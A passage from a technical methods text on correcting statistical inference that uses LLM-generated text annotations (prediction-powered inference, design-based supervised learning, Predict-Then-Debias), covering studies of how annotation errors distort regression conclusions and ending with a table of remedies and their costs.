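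PPI needs a labelled sample from the same population as the other inputs. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that training the model on the labels that later correct it makes the intervals too narrow. Choosing a prompt or threshold with those labels carries a similar risk.

*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) applies the same idea when the text-based variable is the outcome of a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each outcome with

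g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction of the true label Y, R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of selecting the text for labelling. The probabilities can differ between texts, so the method works with sampling by predicted answer, provided that the builder knows them and none is zero.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 datasets by estimating the share of texts in each category from 100 expert labels. On the misinformation dataset, the LLM was 78% accurate, but the share estimated from its raw answers was 9 points off, and only 0.6% of the 95% intervals contained the true share. With DSL, 96% of the intervals contained it, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the expert labels alone. This improvement was almost zero on datasets where the LLM was much less accurate.

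In a question-defined representation, the answers are the predictors, which this version of DSL doesn't cover. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a method that does, called *Predict-Then-Debias*:

corrected weights = weights from model answers on the large sample + (weights from true answers − weights from model answers, both on the labelled sample)

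In the earlier example, errors gave the research question a weight of 0.63 instead of 1, and the irrelevant question about percentages a weight of 0.31 instead of 0. Suppose that on the labelled texts the two weights are 0.97 and 0.02 with true answers, and 0.60 and 0.33 with model answers. The builder corrects each original weight by adding the true-answer weight minus the model-answer weight, which gives 0.63 + 0.37 = 1.00 and 0.31 − 0.31 = 0. To get intervals, the builder resamples all the inputs and repeats the calculation.

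Kluger and colleagues show that these intervals become valid in large samples no matter how inaccurate the model is. In their experiments on real data, uncorrected weights were sometimes wrong by a third or more. More unlabelled data wouldn't fix this. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre, so a larger sample can make a wrong estimate look more certain.

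All these methods correct averages and coefficients, but they don't correct the answer recorded for a new input. If an expert labels 1% of texts and DSL predicts 0.9 for a labelled text whose true answer is "no", the text's corrected value is 0.9 + 100 × (0 − 0.9) = −89.1. Such values average out over many texts but are meaningless as individual answers.

The corrected weights don't improve predictions from noisy answers either. In the example, applying weights of 1 and 0 to the recorded answers explains 54% of the variance, while the refitted readout explains 67%. The builder should report the corrected weights as the effects of the true properties and use the refitted weights for prediction.

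Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5–10% of the texts, but in a collection of 1,000 that is 50–100 labels, which may be too few. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found PPI and DSL unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. With more labels, PPI was on average more accurate than the expert labels alone, and DSL was usually better still. But on one of the four datasets, DSL did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why.

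### Annotation errors and regression conclusions

Recent studies show that LLM errors often change what researchers conclude. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels. Compared with human labels, labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about 50%. Random labels would have led to a wrong conclusion for 53%. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

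A conclusion counted as wrong if the p-values from LLM and human labels fell on opposite sides of 0.05, so a few changed labels could decide borderline cases. The error rate was highest near that threshold but remained substantial far from it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's rates may be lower.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that high annotation accuracy does not guarantee a correct conclusion. In its simulated medical notes, the true coefficient for a drug's effect on side effects was 1.0. Labels from an annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mostly in treated patients, and the estimate was 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed them mostly in untreated patients, and the estimate was 1.43.

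Yang and Wang then had eight LLMs score essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the LLMs' scores. The model whose scores agreed best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, on how Russian state television attributes economic news, some models reversed the original finding.

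In both studies the LLM labels were outcomes, but errors in predictors also distort coefficients. Battaglia and colleagues predicted wages from an accurate classifier's labels of whether job adverts offered remote work. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

It is less clear whether corrections are worth using. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the corrections brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and LLM labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%. This seems to conflict with Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' results, but they measured the error of the estimates, not whether a result was significant. For question weights, reporting the corrected interval next to the one from true labels alone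 shows whether the model's answers added any information.

### Choosing a remedy

The largest loss isn't always the best one to tackle first, because some remedies cost far more than others. Asking 500 questions once about each of 10,000 inputs takes 5 million model calls, and averaging five replies per question takes another 20 million. A builder can test most remedies on the labelled inputs before paying to apply them to the remaining inputs.

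New questions should come from errors that remain with oracle answers:

1. Fit the readout on oracle answers, and predict the targets of labelled inputs that it has not seen.
2. Collect the inputs with targets far above the prediction, and those with targets far below it.
3. Have an LLM write questions whose answers differ between the two groups.
4. Get oracle answers to these questions for a fresh set of inputs, and keep the questions that raise O there.

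The fourth step needs fresh inputs because an LLM can nearly always find some difference between two small groups of texts. Deciding which questions to drop needs similar care. If 500 questions have no effect and the builder tests each at the 5% level, about 25 will look significant by chance. *evalci* includes standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

In the table, N is the number of inputs in the full collection, L is the number with oracle answers, and M is the number of questions. Costs assume one question per call. For classifier heads, N is instead the number of training texts per question, about 1,000 in CQG-MBQA.

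| Pattern of losses | Action | Cost | Result that would show the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large coverage loss, and the remaining errors share a topic | Write questions from the readout's residual errors | Per new question: N calls and at least L labels | O does not rise on fresh inputs, or the same number of paraphrases raises A₁ as much |
| Large random-error loss | Average k replies | (k − 1) × M × N calls, no labels | The score hardly changes between one reply and five |
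| Large misreading loss spread over many questions | Replace the answerer | M × L calls to test, M × N to switch, no new labels | The new answerer makes the same errors, and the misreading loss stays the same |
| Large misreading loss from a few questions, with errors that share a feature | Reword those questions | Per question: L calls to test, N to rerun, and perhaps 100 labels for difficult cases | The same errors remain under the new wording, or new ones replace them |
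| O rises when experts rate degree instead of answering yes or no | Use graded answers | M × L new ratings and M × N calls | A₁ does not rise on new inputs, or it rises only through leakage |
| A question has low reliability, and removing it leaves O and A₁ unchanged | Drop the question | No calls or labels; saves N calls per reply | O falls on fresh inputs without the question, so it needed better answers |
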